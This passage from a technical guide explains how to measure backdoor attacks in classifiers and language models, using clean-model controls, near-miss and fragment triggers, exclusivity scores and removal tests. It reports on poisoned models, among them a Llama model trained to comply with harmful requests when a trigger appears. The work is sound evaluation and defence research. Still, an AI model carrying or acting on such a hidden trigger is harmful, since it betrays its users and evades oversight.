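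The third weakness is that ASRD depends on the choice of clean model. The clean model should have the same design, training settings and unaltered examples as the poisoned model, and the same starting weights if both began from a downloaded model. Even then, the backdoor isn't the only difference between them, because only the poisoned model was trained on examples containing the trigger. If the trigger is biblical English, the clean model may misclassify text because the style is unfamiliar, while the poisoned model was trained on that style. Subtracting the clean model's rate then removes errors that the poisoned model might not have made.

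A second control, trained on data that contain the trigger but don't tie it to the target label, can help separate the effects of a backdoor from those of having seen the trigger in training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoored language models, used a control trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger. Its method for finding unknown triggers ranked the true trigger highly in three of the backdoored models, but also in their controls. A high rank therefore showed that a model had learned to recognize the trigger, but not that the trigger switched on a backdoor. The paper recommends adding each candidate trigger to clean prompts and comparing the answers with those of the original model.

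### The difference between the two trigger effects

ASRD uses only triggered inputs, so it ignores what the two models do when the trigger is absent. A fuller comparison uses all four rates. The evaluator calculates the effect of adding the trigger in each model, then subtracts one effect from the other:

effect in a model = ASR with the trigger − ASR without the trigger

difference between the effects = effect in the poisoned model − effect in the clean model

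Suppose the poisoned model's ASR is 40% without the trigger and 95% with it, while the clean model's is 5% without it and 10% with it. ASRD is then 95 − 10 = 85 points. Only 50 of those points come from the trigger's greater effect on the poisoned model, since it raised that model's rate by 55 points and the clean model's by 5. The other 35 points reflect a bias towards the target label that poisoning created even in inputs with no trigger.

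The difference between the trigger's effects on the two models equals the signed ASRD minus the gap between their rates without the trigger. The two measures agree when that gap is zero. They will often be close for a well-hidden backdoor, because an attacker wants the poisoned model to behave normally on ordinary inputs.

The correction can lower or raise the estimate. In the traffic-sign test by Gu and colleagues, comparing the models only on triggered signs gives a difference in accuracy of 80.7 points. The difference between the effects is 77.1, because the poisoned model was already less accurate on unmarked signs. For the language model in *BadEngram*, ASRD is 59.2 points and the difference between the effects is 61.8, because the backdoored model complied with fewer harmful requests than the clean one when the trigger was absent.

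The four rates also help to explain a high clean rate. On hate speech, the clean BERT model gave 88.55% of the poetry-style posts the target label. The poetic style may have caused this, or the model may have given most of the original posts that label too. The difference between the effects could be about 1.5 points in both cases, so an evaluator should report each effect as well as the difference. The cause is clearer for film reviews. BERT models in the same study were about 90% accurate on them, so the clean model's rate without the trigger was probably near 10%, and rewriting must have raised it a great deal.

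*BAFFLE* (2022) reports both effects for agents trained on recorded data to control robots or drive. The triggers reduced the performance of clean agents by 3.3% on average and that of poisoned agents by 27.4%. The comparison was meant to test whether the triggers worked merely as adversarial perturbations, and it shows clearly that most of the poisoned agents' loss came from the backdoors. The clean agents lost 4.0% in robot control but only 1.3% in driving, where the trigger was smaller relative to the input.

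Many evaluations still omit such controls. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes ASR and accuracy on ordinary inputs as the two usual measures of an attack, and neither requires running triggered inputs through a clean model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) is an exception. It describes a competition to find triggers in models that forecast a series of measurements. The organisers checked that the clean model had no significant reaction to any of the triggers they planted. This is a sensible check before an experiment, but publishing the size of the clean model's reaction would let readers judge what "no significant reaction" means.

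### Trigger-like patterns in clean image models

Some patterns work as triggers even on image models that nobody has attacked, so the clean control has to account for them. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 normally trained models, 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers, for such patterns. They found 315, with at least one in every model, and call them inherent backdoors.

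Researchers took the forms of known backdoor triggers, such as a patch or a colour filter, and used optimisation to find versions that sent as many inputs as possible to a chosen label. They counted a version only if it changed the input no more than the corresponding planted attack did. In one widely used image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for the planted patch, sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the target label. In a clean text model, the single word "tomatoes" had a similar effect on about 90% of film reviews.

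Some kinds of trigger were much easier to find than others. The table gives average ASRs for 20 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| Form of the pattern | Average ASR in clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88.31% |
| Faint picture blended over the whole image | 86.39% |
| Colour or style filter | 67.99% |
| Slight warping | 31.50% |

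Tao and colleagues calculate these rates over the whole test set, so images that already belong to the target class could account for up to 10 points of each. The top row is also a doubtful example of a trigger, because an image that is half aeroplane arguably deserves the label "aeroplane". Tao and colleagues call this result unsurprising.

They conclude that the training data are the main cause. They trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the same dataset and searched each model for a patch. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two models between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) similarly blames a strong spurious correlation in the clean training data. This is a good reason to train the clean control on the same ordinary data as the poisoned model. A control trained on other data might not share the weakness,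 and the evaluator would then mistake the weakness for a planted backdoor.

The researchers searched for patterns that worked, so these results don't show that an arbitrary square will fool a clean model. Reese and colleagues describe a test that compares such patterns with planted triggers, in which a team optimised patches against clean and poisoned traffic-sign models. The team varied the size of the patch and placed it either on the sign or in the background. Large patches fooled both kinds of model. On average, the poisoned models were slightly less vulnerable than the clean ones. An absolute difference such as ASRD would not show which kind was more vulnerable.

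With small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted triggers, only poisoned models had a long tail of high ASRs. Among patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time and whose true class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong label as that trigger. Most of these also looked like the trigger, so the search had rediscovered the backdoor. After the team excluded patches that shared a true or target label with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models had similar results.

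The team also replaced each optimised patch with a black patch, random noise or an unfamiliar road sign of the same size. In the background, black patches and noise had no effect at any size. On the sign, black patches sometimes worked, but small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs almost always had an ASR below 10%. Covering part of a sign can therefore cause some errors, but high success rates required specially chosen content. An evaluator can use the same control for any patch trigger, and it requires only a few more runs of the model.

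In an earlier experiment with similar results, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) constructed alternative triggers for TrojAI models. For all eight poisoned classifiers, the best of four alternative triggers had an attack success rate of 100%. Two clean classifiers still labelled more than half of the images correctly with such triggers added. The contrast is clear, but the triggers may still have caused many errors in the clean classifiers.

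Not every weakness of this kind is a patch. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could build a pitch on a military base to make the model call it a school. They propose measuring such a weakness by how much a feature raises the error rate while the true class stays the same:

effect of a feature = P(error | feature present, class y) − P(error | feature absent, class y)

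Fixing the class prevents a change in the true label from being counted as a model error. The formula gives a causal effect only if the feature is independent of the image's other incidental features, which the authors acknowledge is a strong assumption. If most photographs of bases with pitches were also taken in poor light, the light might be causing the errors.

### Positive, neutral and negative triggers

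Researchers can also use clean models to sort triggers by their effect on predictions before any poisoning. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a positive trigger as one that moves a clean classifier's output for an input closer to the target label. A negative trigger moves it further away, and a neutral trigger doesn't affect the prediction. The definition depends on both the input and the target label, so a pattern that is positive for "dog" may be negative for "cat".

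To compare the trigger types on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the training images with each trigger and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model and a poisoned one. The patch came from *BadNets*, and the faint, computed Marksman pattern came from *Marksman Backdoor*. ASRD is again calculated from the two rates.

| Trigger | Clean model's ASR (%) | Poisoned model's ASR (%) | ASRD (points) |
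|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74.82 | 99.91 | 25.09 |
| Neutral: patch | 0.52 | 99.87 | 99.35 |
| Neutral: *Marksman* pattern | 0.63 | 32.77 | 32.14 |
| Negative | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The clean model's rate for the patch is what ordinary mistakes would produce. Clean models of this design were 94.32% accurate, and at that accuracy the earlier formula gives an ASR of about 0.6% for a trigger with no effect. The patch therefore seems neutral in practice as well as in theory. Huang and colleagues believe most backdoor triggers are neutral, but the style triggers that Shen and colleagues applied to film reviews look strongly positive.

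The positive trigger and the patch had almost the same ASR on the poisoned models, but the positive trigger's ASRD was 74 points lower because the clean model already gave most of the images with that trigger the target label. Poisoning captured 99.6% of the rest, so the low ASRD does not mean that the positive trigger's backdoor was much weaker than the patch's.

A clean model's response to a positive trigger depends on the network used to compute the trigger. In another test, Huang and colleagues computed such triggers from four different clean networks and applied them to one clean classifier. The ASR ranged from 40.89% to 75.52%, and it was highest when the network and the classifier had the same design. On the poisoned classifier, the ASR ranged from 81.57% to 96.82%. If an evaluator used a clean control with a different design from the network that produced the trigger, the clean ASR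 could be much too low, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the difference to the backdoor.

### Side-effect inputs

Poisoning can also change how a model treats inputs without a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an ideal backdoor as one where the poisoned and clean models differ only on inputs with the trigger. Real poisoned models also differ from clean ones on some trigger-free inputs, which they call side-effect inputs. They call the output changes that the attacker wanted on triggered inputs "intentional changes" and those on side-effect inputs "abnormal changes".

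The idea is part of a theory of what makes backdoors detectable. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) treats the ordinary task and the backdoored one as two probability distributions over inputs and labels, and defines the tasks' similarity as 1 minus the distance between these distributions. Ideally, only inputs with the trigger contribute to that distance, but in a real model side-effect inputs contribute too. More side-effect inputs move the poisoned model's behaviour further from the ordinary task, which should make the backdoor easier to detect.

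An evaluator can estimate how common side effects are from the disagreement rate, which is 1 minus the agreement rate described in the previous section. Taken literally, the TrojAI report's definition counts every disagreement between the poisoned and clean models as a side effect, so the evaluator again needs a second clean model as a baseline. If the two clean models disagree on 6% of inputs and the poisoned model disagrees with each of them on 9%, poisoning has probably had some effect on ordinary inputs. The 3-point gap is only a rough estimate of the effect's size, because poisoning may also have changed labels on inputs where the clean models already disagreed.

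The disagreement rate includes changes that the difference between the trigger effects leaves out. That difference counts only target labels, so it doesn't show whether the poisoned model has started to confuse two other classes. But in some disagreements, the poisoned model is right and the clean one is wrong. The evaluator should therefore sort the disagreements by whether the poisoned model gave the true label, the target label or another wrong label. If many involve the target label, it is worth checking those inputs for anything that resembles the trigger, such as a yellow object on a road sign.

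## Testing how exactly the trigger must match

A poisoned model may respond to many patterns besides the one its attacker chose. Ordinary test inputs rarely reveal this because few of them contain anything like the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sentence about going to the cinema, but almost any sentence of that kind activates the backdoor. If 10 of 10,000 eligible test reviews contain such a sentence, and all 10 get the target label as a result, ASR without the trigger rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The backdoor then looks precise, even though only 10 reviews could show whether similar sentences activate it.

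Evaluators therefore add near-miss triggers on purpose. A near-miss trigger resembles the trigger or contains part of it, but is not the trigger. If T′(x) is the input x with a near-miss trigger added, the basic measurement is:

near-miss rate = (inputs with y ≠ t and f(T′(x)) = t) ÷ (inputs with y ≠ t)

This is the ASR formula with another pattern in place of the trigger, so the evaluator needs the same control, a clean model tested on the same altered inputs. Some papers instead report accuracy on inputs with a near-miss trigger. Accuracy counts every wrong label as an error, whether or not it is the target label.

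A high near-miss rate means that a family of patterns activates the backdoor, and that ordinary users are more likely to set it off by accident. It doesn't weaken the evidence that the model has a backdoor.

### Parts of a trigger sentence

In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether part of a trigger sentence was enough to activate the backdoor. They poisoned a BERT model that classified film reviews, then inserted either the full trigger or a shortened version into reviews from outside the target class. The table shows the share of these reviews that the model gave the target label.

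| Inserted sentence | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend (the trigger) | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| I have watched this movie with my friends | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| I have watched this movie last weekend | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 5.77% | 39.59% |
| My friends have watched this movie last weekend | not given | 80.31% |
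| My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | not given | 12.31% |

"I have watched this movie with my friends", which someone might write in an ordinary review, worked almost as well as the full trigger. The clean model's rates stayed close to its ordinary error rate, so the sentences themselves weren't pushing reviews towards the target label. Testing accuracy on ordinary reviews wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the poisoned model scored 93.41% and the clean model 93.46%.

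Yang and colleagues call the rate for one fragment its false triggered rate (FTR). The FTR of the whole trigger is the average over its fragments:

FTR of the trigger = (sum of the fragments' FTRs) ÷ (number of fragments)

In principle the average covers every fragment people would use in real life, but in practice they chose five for each trigger. Strictly, a fragment's FTR should be measured on reviews that already contain it. They inserted the fragments instead because a test set may contain very few such reviews, and because comparing fragments on different reviews would be unfair.

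The average FTR was 63.85% for the film reviews, 55.23% for Amazon product reviews and 72.02% for Yelp reviews. For two sets of online comments, which the models classified as toxic or harmless, it was 88.00% and 99.23%. In both of these models, the phrase "Here are my thoughts" had an FTR above 99%.

An average FTR can hide which part of the trigger the model has learned. The Amazon trigger was "I have bought it from a store with my friends last weekend", and five fragments of it had an average FTR of 55.23%. The two fragments that ended in "last weekend" had FTRs of 99.89% and 99.50%, while the three without those words had 45.21%, 24.80% and 6.77%. The model had probably come to rely mainly on "last weekend", and an evaluator could check this by inserting those two words alone.

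Yang and colleagues also looked at the film review model's attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word. The scores were concentrated on the trigger sentence and stayed high when only a fragment of it was present. This fits the results in the table, although attention scores can't prove which words caused a label.

Testing fragments can also show that a backdoor is precise. The same paper describes a second film review model meant to respond only when the words "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" all appeared. Its ASR was 95.66% and its average FTR was 8.35%. On the three fragments also tested on the clean model, the backdoored model gave the target label 8.12% of the time on average, compared with 6.46% for the clean model. Ordinary mistakes therefore account for all but 1.66 percentage points of its FTR on those fragments.

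### Near-trigger accuracy in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) define a more recent measure, near-trigger accuracy, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. It is the share of inputs with a similar but distinct trigger on which the model does not show the backdoor behaviour, so the near-miss rate is 1 minus the near-trigger accuracy. They studied language models that generate text, so their results don't carry over directly to classifiers.

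In one group of experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German in response to a trigger of three Latin words. After a few training steps on poisoned examples alone, the model still never switched language on text with nothing added, but its near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat. Further training on clean data soon brought near-trigger accuracy back to almost 100%, while ASR declined only slowly. An evaluator who tested the model straight after poisoning would therefore have found the backdoor less precise than it later became. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples during training, near-trigger accuracy stayed high.

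In another group of experiments, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. One poisoned model complied with 96% of the requests when the trigger was present and with none when nothing was added. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning it complied with 7% of the requests that carried a near-miss trigger, which a test on clean inputs alone would have missed.

That 7% is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't list its near-triggers, so they could differ from the trigger by one letter or by every word. Odd text might also make a model with no backdoor comply more often, as it may have done with the clean model in *BadEngram*.

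### Another image's trigger and a random warp

In some image attacks, a program computes a different trigger for every image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduced a cross-trigger test for these attacks. The evaluator computes the trigger for one randomly chosen image and puts it on a different test image. The model passes if it gives the test image its true label. The test doesn't apply to a fixed trigger, such as a yellow square, because the trigger is the same for every image.

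*WaNet* has a similar noise test for its trigger, a slight warping of the image. The evaluator warps each image at random instead of using the attacker's warp, and the model should again give the true label. The table shows both tests. The *WaNet* figures for CIFAR-10 are averages over eight models, each with its own randomly generated trigger warp.

| Test and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Accuracy with the near-miss trigger (%) |
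|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-trigger, MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| Cross-trigger, CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| Cross-trigger, traffic signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |
| Noise, MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 99.40 | 93.16 |
| Noise, traffic signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |

On CIFAR-10, another image's trigger lowered accuracy by 6.49 points and a random warp lowered it by 1.26. Most near-miss triggers therefore had no effect, but the figures don't show how often the backdoor fired. In the cross-trigger test, the model mislabelled 11.84% of the images. If all those errors were the target label and the test set had ten equal classes, the backdoor fired on about 13% of images from the other nine classes. If the mismatched patterns only made the images harder to classify, that rate could have been close to zero. Counting the target labels or running a clean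 model on the same images would show which explanation is right.

Nguyen and Tran, who also wrote *WaNet*, trained the models in both papers on correctly labelled images with the same kinds of mismatched trigger that they used in the tests. Good results on new images therefore show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of near miss, such as half of the right pattern or a fainter version of the right warp.

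*WaNet* also contains good evidence that clean accuracy and ASR can't show what a model has learned. Training some models without the mismatched warps left both figures about the same. A search of these models for the smallest pattern that would produce the target label found a few scattered points. The paper concludes that the models had learned traces that warping leaves in individual pixels rather than the warp itself.

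### Bandanas, sunglasses and other accessories

A physical trigger has many natural near misses, because people own similar objects. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers and trained face recognition models to identify them. A poisoned model was meant to identify anyone wearing the trigger object as the target. On one type of network, the ASR was 98% with a bandana as the trigger and 100% with a pair of sunglasses.

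The researchers then took new photographs of people wearing 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. For each accessory they measured the false positive rate, meaning how often it activated the backdoor. In the bandana models, more than half of the accessories had a rate above 50%, and headbands and hats had some of the highest rates. In the sunglasses models, the average rate was 20%. The team also tried 15 other pairs of sunglasses on these models, and only one pair activated the backdoor.

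Other sunglasses had less effect than a mixed set of accessories, which seems odd. Wenger and colleagues traced the low rates to the training data, in which three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses. Those photographs had correct labels, so the models were trained on examples in which eyewear alone didn't indicate the target. When the team removed the three volunteers' photographs and trained new models, all 15 pairs of sunglasses had a false positive rate of 100%, and the average for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

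Removing three people also left the models with seven classes instead of ten and with less training data, so the eyeglasses were not the only thing that changed. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the team retrained the bandana models with added, correctly labelled photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, false positives fell considerably, though not to zero. How closely an object must match the trigger therefore depends partly on which similar objects appear, with correct labels, in the training data, and it can vary widely between models that have the same sunglasses as their trigger.

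The study doesn't report how clean models labelled people wearing the accessories. A mask or scarf hides part of the face, which would cause some mistakes in any model. But there are ten possible names, so these mistakes should be spread over several wrong ones and are unlikely to explain rates above 50% for one target. They could explain more of the 20% average in the sunglasses models.

### Backdoors that need a source class as well as a trigger

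A backdoor can depend on the input's class as well as on the trigger. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) distinguishes source-agnostic backdoors, which fire on triggered inputs from any class, from source-specific ones, which fire only if the input also belongs to a source class that the attacker chose. For example, a source-specific backdoor in a face recognition model might fire when one particular employee wears sunglasses, but not when anyone else does.

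A single ASR for all classes makes such a narrow backdoor look weak, so the evaluator needs two rates. If S is the set of source classes:

source ASR = (inputs with y in S and f(T(x)) = t) ÷ (inputs with y in S)

non-source rate = (inputs with y not in S, y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) ÷ (inputs with y not in S and y ≠ t)

A successful source-specific backdoor has a high source ASR and a low non-source rate. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), the trigger sent 97% of images from the source class to the target label, while the model misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. If a task had ten equal classes, one of them the source, and all the misclassified images got the target label, the ordinary ASR would be (97 + 8 × 12.1) ÷ 9, or only about 21.5%.

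The two rates can also show that a backdoor isn't very selective. *T-Backdoor* (2026) tested source-specific attacks on spiking neural networks, which process information as timed pulses. The data were CIFAR-10 images recorded by a camera that registers changes in brightness as events. The tests used three source classes and three types of trigger, which altered the timing or rate of these events.

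| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all classes (%) | Clean accuracy, source classes (%) | Source ASR (%) | Non-source rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 67.1 | 49.67 | 83.67 | 28.00 |
| Rate | 68.2 | 54.00 | 79.00 | 41.33 |
| Jitter | 67.4 | 51.67 | 80.67 | 26.83 |

The triggers also worked on more than a quarter of the inputs they should not have affected, so the source ASRs are less impressive than they look alone. The paper concludes that the attack needs further changes to perform well. The models also misclassified about half of the source inputs without a trigger, and may already have assigned the target label to some of them. The table doesn't give the target-label rates for untriggered inputs, so a reader can't tell how much of either success rate the triggers caused.

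*CASSOCK* (2023) reports that a high ASR combined with a low false positive rate was hard to achieve in earlier source-specific attacks. An evaluator should therefore not compare two such attacks on source ASR alone, since one may score higher merely because its backdoor responds more readily to inputs from every class.

The names of these rates are a trap for readers. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses "suspicion rate" for the real trigger on the wrong classes and "false positive rate" for similar objects on the source class. Other papers use almost the same words for different tests:

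| Name | Pattern added | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| False triggered rate, Yang and colleagues | Part of the trigger | All classes except the target |
| False trigger rate, *T-Backdoor* | The real trigger | Non-source classes |
| Suspicion rate, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* | The real trigger | Non-source classes |
| False positive rate, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* | A similar object | The source class |
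| False positive rate, Wenger and colleagues | A similar object | Photographs of the volunteers |

The first two share the abbreviation FTR. A backdoor could do well on one and badly on the other, because a model may respond only to the exact trigger but do so whatever the class of the input. For a source-specific backdoor, a full test adds the real trigger and the near-miss triggers separately to source and non-source inputs, and reports a rate for each of the four combinations.

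### The exclusivity score

All the tests above use a hand-picked list of near-miss triggers. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score for image triggers that instead uses a search to find how far the trigger can be distorted before it stops working.

Write the trigger as a set of pixel values, and let δ be a change to those values. The size of a change, ‖δ‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The score uses two such lengths. The first, ‖δ_max‖, is the largest change after which the trigger still produces the target label. The second, ‖δ_b‖, is the largest change that the permitted range allows, which moves every value to whichever end of the range is further away. For one image:

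exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ ÷ ‖δ_b‖)^(r√n)

Here r is the width of the permitted range and n is the number of pixels in the trigger. Qiu and colleagues average the score over 100 triggered images by default. A score of 0% means that even the largest possible distortion can leave the backdoor working, and 100% means that only the exact trigger works.

They measured four existing attacks on CIFAR-10. All had an ASR of at least 99%, but their exclusivity differed:

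| Trigger | ASR (%) | Exclusivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of random pixels | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Picture blended faintly over the image | 99.79 | 0.99 |
| Pattern computed for each image (the attack by Nguyen and Tran) | 99.93 | 6.18 |
| Faint noise computed for each image | 99.03 | 21.98 |

In the cross-trigger test, Nguyen and Tran's own model mostly ignored triggers that belonged to other images, which suggests a precise backdoor. The exclusivity of 6.18% in the third row suggests a loose one. A backdoor can produce both results because the cross-trigger test swaps in another image's trigger, while the exclusivity test looks for the most distorted version of the trigger that still works.

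The score depends on the trained model and its data as well as on the trigger. The same kind of patch scored 0.00% with one network on CIFAR-10 and 34.01% with a different network on TinyImageNet, a 200-class image dataset.

Nobody can calculate ‖δ_max‖ exactly for a large network, so Qiu and colleagues approximate it with an optimisation search. If the search misses the largest tolerable distortion, the backdoor will look more exclusive than it is. For the patch on CIFAR-10, the simplest version of their search found a distortion of length 5.13, and the full version found one of 7.76. Scores from different search methods therefore aren't comparable.

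The exponent also makes it risky to compare triggers of different sizes. For example, suppose two triggers with values between 0 and 1 both tolerate 90% of the largest possible change. A trigger covering 36 pixels would have an exclusivity of 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, while one covering 1,024 pixels would have an exclusivity of 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. The formula includes the exponent to allow for differences in size and range, but here it gives very different scores for the same proportional tolerance.

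A search that is free to change every pixel of a patch may also end at a pattern unrelated to the trigger. Tao and colleagues found patches that fool clean models, and the search could end at one of those. An evaluator can check for this by adding the distorted trigger to the same images and running them through a clean model. Even if the clean model is not fooled, the search may have found an entirely different pattern that activates the same backdoor, which matters most when someone is trying to remove the backdoor.

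The score also gives only the largest distortion that still activates the backdoor. A backdoor that tolerates one large, carefully computed change may still fail after many smaller ones. If the concern is accidental activation, the rates for realistic near misses are more useful.

### Choosing near-miss triggers

Results from Yang and colleagues show how much the FTR depends on which fragments are tested. They averaged over 3, 5, 7 and 9 fragments of the film review trigger, got FTRs of 75.55%, 63.85%, 66.01% and 64.43%, and concluded that five fragments were enough. That is reasonable for fragments of the kind they chose, but the choice could still bias the average even if the average is stable. Of the five fragments in the earlier table, the three with the lowest FTRs average 44.1% and the three with the highest average 89.1%. Two evaluators could test the same model with three sensible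 fragments each, and one could report an FTR about twice as high as the other's.

The evaluator should therefore decide what the test is for, then fix the list before running the model. To estimate how often users will activate the backdoor by accident, the evaluator should list things users are likely to write, wear or photograph, and weight each one's activation rate by how common it is. "Here are my thoughts", for example, will turn up far more often than a clumsy fragment of the same sentence. Small controlled changes are better for finding out what the model has learned. For a sentence, the evaluator can remove one phrase at a time, change the word order or substitute synonyms. For a square on a road sign, the evaluator can change its colour, size, shape and position separately, then in combination.

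The list should range from very close matches to distant ones, so that the evaluator can report roughly where the backdoor stops responding. Almost any backdoor would look precise if tested only on distant patterns, and loose if tested only on patterns that hardly differ from the trigger. Using only close matches would also be unfair when the trigger is a physical object, since the real trigger also looks different in every photograph.

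Evaluators should report near misses that appeared in the training data with correct labels separately from new ones, because the model was trained to classify them correctly, as with the eyeglasses and the random warps. If the evaluator didn't build the model and can't inspect its training data, a low near-miss rate on a few obvious variants is weaker evidence of precision, because the attacker may have trained the model to ignore those variants.

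The evaluator should report a separate rate for each near miss, with the clean model's rate beside it, and publish the patterns themselves. The highest rate matters as much as the average. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* points out that an attacker can't anticipate every similar object in the real world, and neither can an evaluator. A low rate is therefore evidence about the near misses tested and others like them, but it doesn't show that only the trigger will activate the backdoor.

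## Testing whether the trigger or the content decides the label

If a model classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, the square may have activated a backdoor. But the square may instead be covering a letter the model uses to recognize the sign, or the model may misclassify that sign even without the square. An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by changing one part of the input at a time and running the model again.

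| Change to the input | Result if the trigger decides the label | Result if the content decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trigger | The true label returns | The label stays the same |
| Put the trigger on other content | The new input gets the target label | The new input keeps its own label |
| Keep the trigger and replace the content | The target label stays | The label changes with the content |
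| Put an inert pattern of the same size in the trigger's place | The true label returns | The label stays the same |

An inert pattern is one that the model barely responds to, such as random noise. If covering the same part of the image with an inert pattern produces the target label as often as the trigger does, the trigger's appearance doesn't matter.

If the evaluator has a clean copy of the trigger, adding it to other content is the same as replacing the content under it, and the share of test inputs that then get the attacker's label is the ordinary attack success rate (ASR). The two tests differ when the trigger is already part of an image and no clean copy is available. To move the trigger, the evaluator then has to find it and cut it out. The evaluator can replace the content without finding the trigger, by blending other pictures into the image.

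### Removing the trigger

When software adds the trigger, the evaluator can go back to the original file, so comparing the classifier's labels for x and T(x) already tests removal. A photograph of someone wearing a bandana has no original without the trigger. The evaluator can take a second photograph without the bandana, or cut the bandana out of the first and fill the hole.

What replaces a covered trigger affects the classifier's accuracy. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) finds the region with the most influence on the label, covers it with a neutral colour and then uses a generative network to paint in what was probably underneath. Without the painting step, accuracy fell by as much as 10%. An evaluator who only greys out the trigger may therefore see the target label disappear without the true label coming back, which is weak evidence about the backdoor.

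They tested the full system on four poisoned models, each with an ASR of 100% before treatment. The table gives the ASR after treatment and the accuracy on ordinary and triggered images.

| Task | ASR after treatment (%) | Ordinary images, untreated (%) | Ordinary images, treated (%) | Triggered images, treated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
| German traffic signs | 0.00 | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
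| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12 | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
| Faces | 0.00 | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

After the removal, the classifier gave almost all triggered images their true labels, which is strong evidence that the removed regions had caused the target labels. On traffic signs, the removal harmed ordinary images more than triggered ones, probably because the most influential region of a triggered sign is the sticker, while on an ordinary sign it is part of the sign itself. An evaluator should always apply the removal to some ordinary images as well, to measure the damage it does.

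Removal was less complete for a face recognition backdoor that was meant to work only on 50 of 170 people. Treatment lowered its attack success rate on those 50 people from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues could have lowered it further, but only by making the model less accurate.

### Moving the trigger, with an inert pattern as a control

In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) combined the transfer test with the inert-pattern control to catch malicious images while a model was in use, without knowing the trigger. They used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that contributed most to a label, to find a suspect region. They pasted this region onto 100 clean images and counted how many got the suspect image's label. They then filled the region with random noise, pasted it onto the same images and recorded the model's average confidence.

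A trigger pasted onto other images should change many of their labels, while noise pasted in its place should leave the model confident. A large piece of an ordinary picture may also change many labels, but only because it hides the objects underneath, so noise of the same size will also lower the model's confidence. Chou and colleagues plotted the number of changed labels against the model's confidence under noise for ordinary images, and flagged any image that fell well outside their range.

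| Model and attack | Images that fooled the model | Of these, detected | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored face recognition model | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 0.3% |
| Poisoned road-sign model, flower sticker as trigger | 134 of 145 | 114 (85%) | 13.1% |
| Clean model, adversarial patch | 338 of 400 | 333 (98.5%) | 4.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to a coarse Grad-CAM map, which made the suspect region include parts of the sign. Pasting such a region copies image content along with the trigger. An evaluator who knows the trigger can avoid this by cutting along its edge. As a further control, they can paste an equally large piece from elsewhere in the image.

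In the last row of the table, the patch produced the same label on different images even though nobody had planted a backdoor in that model. A transfer test therefore can't prove by itself that a backdoor was planted, and the evaluator still needs the comparison with a clean model.

Average confidence is a rather indirect control, so if the target label is known, it is better to count how often an inert pattern produces that label. Suppose 3% of eligible images get the target label with nothing added, 12% with a square of noise where the trigger would go, and 95% with the trigger. Covering that part of the image then accounts for about 9 percentage points of the increase, and the trigger's own appearance for the other 83.

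The noise has to be inert for the model being tested. An attacker could train a model to react to a known control pattern, so Chou and colleagues recommend choosing the pattern after training. In the face recognition test, noise and a checkerboard gave almost identical results. The control becomes less useful as the trigger grows, because a large inert pattern also hides the object. Partly transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image could escape detection and still succeed about 90% of the time.

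### Keeping the trigger and replacing the content

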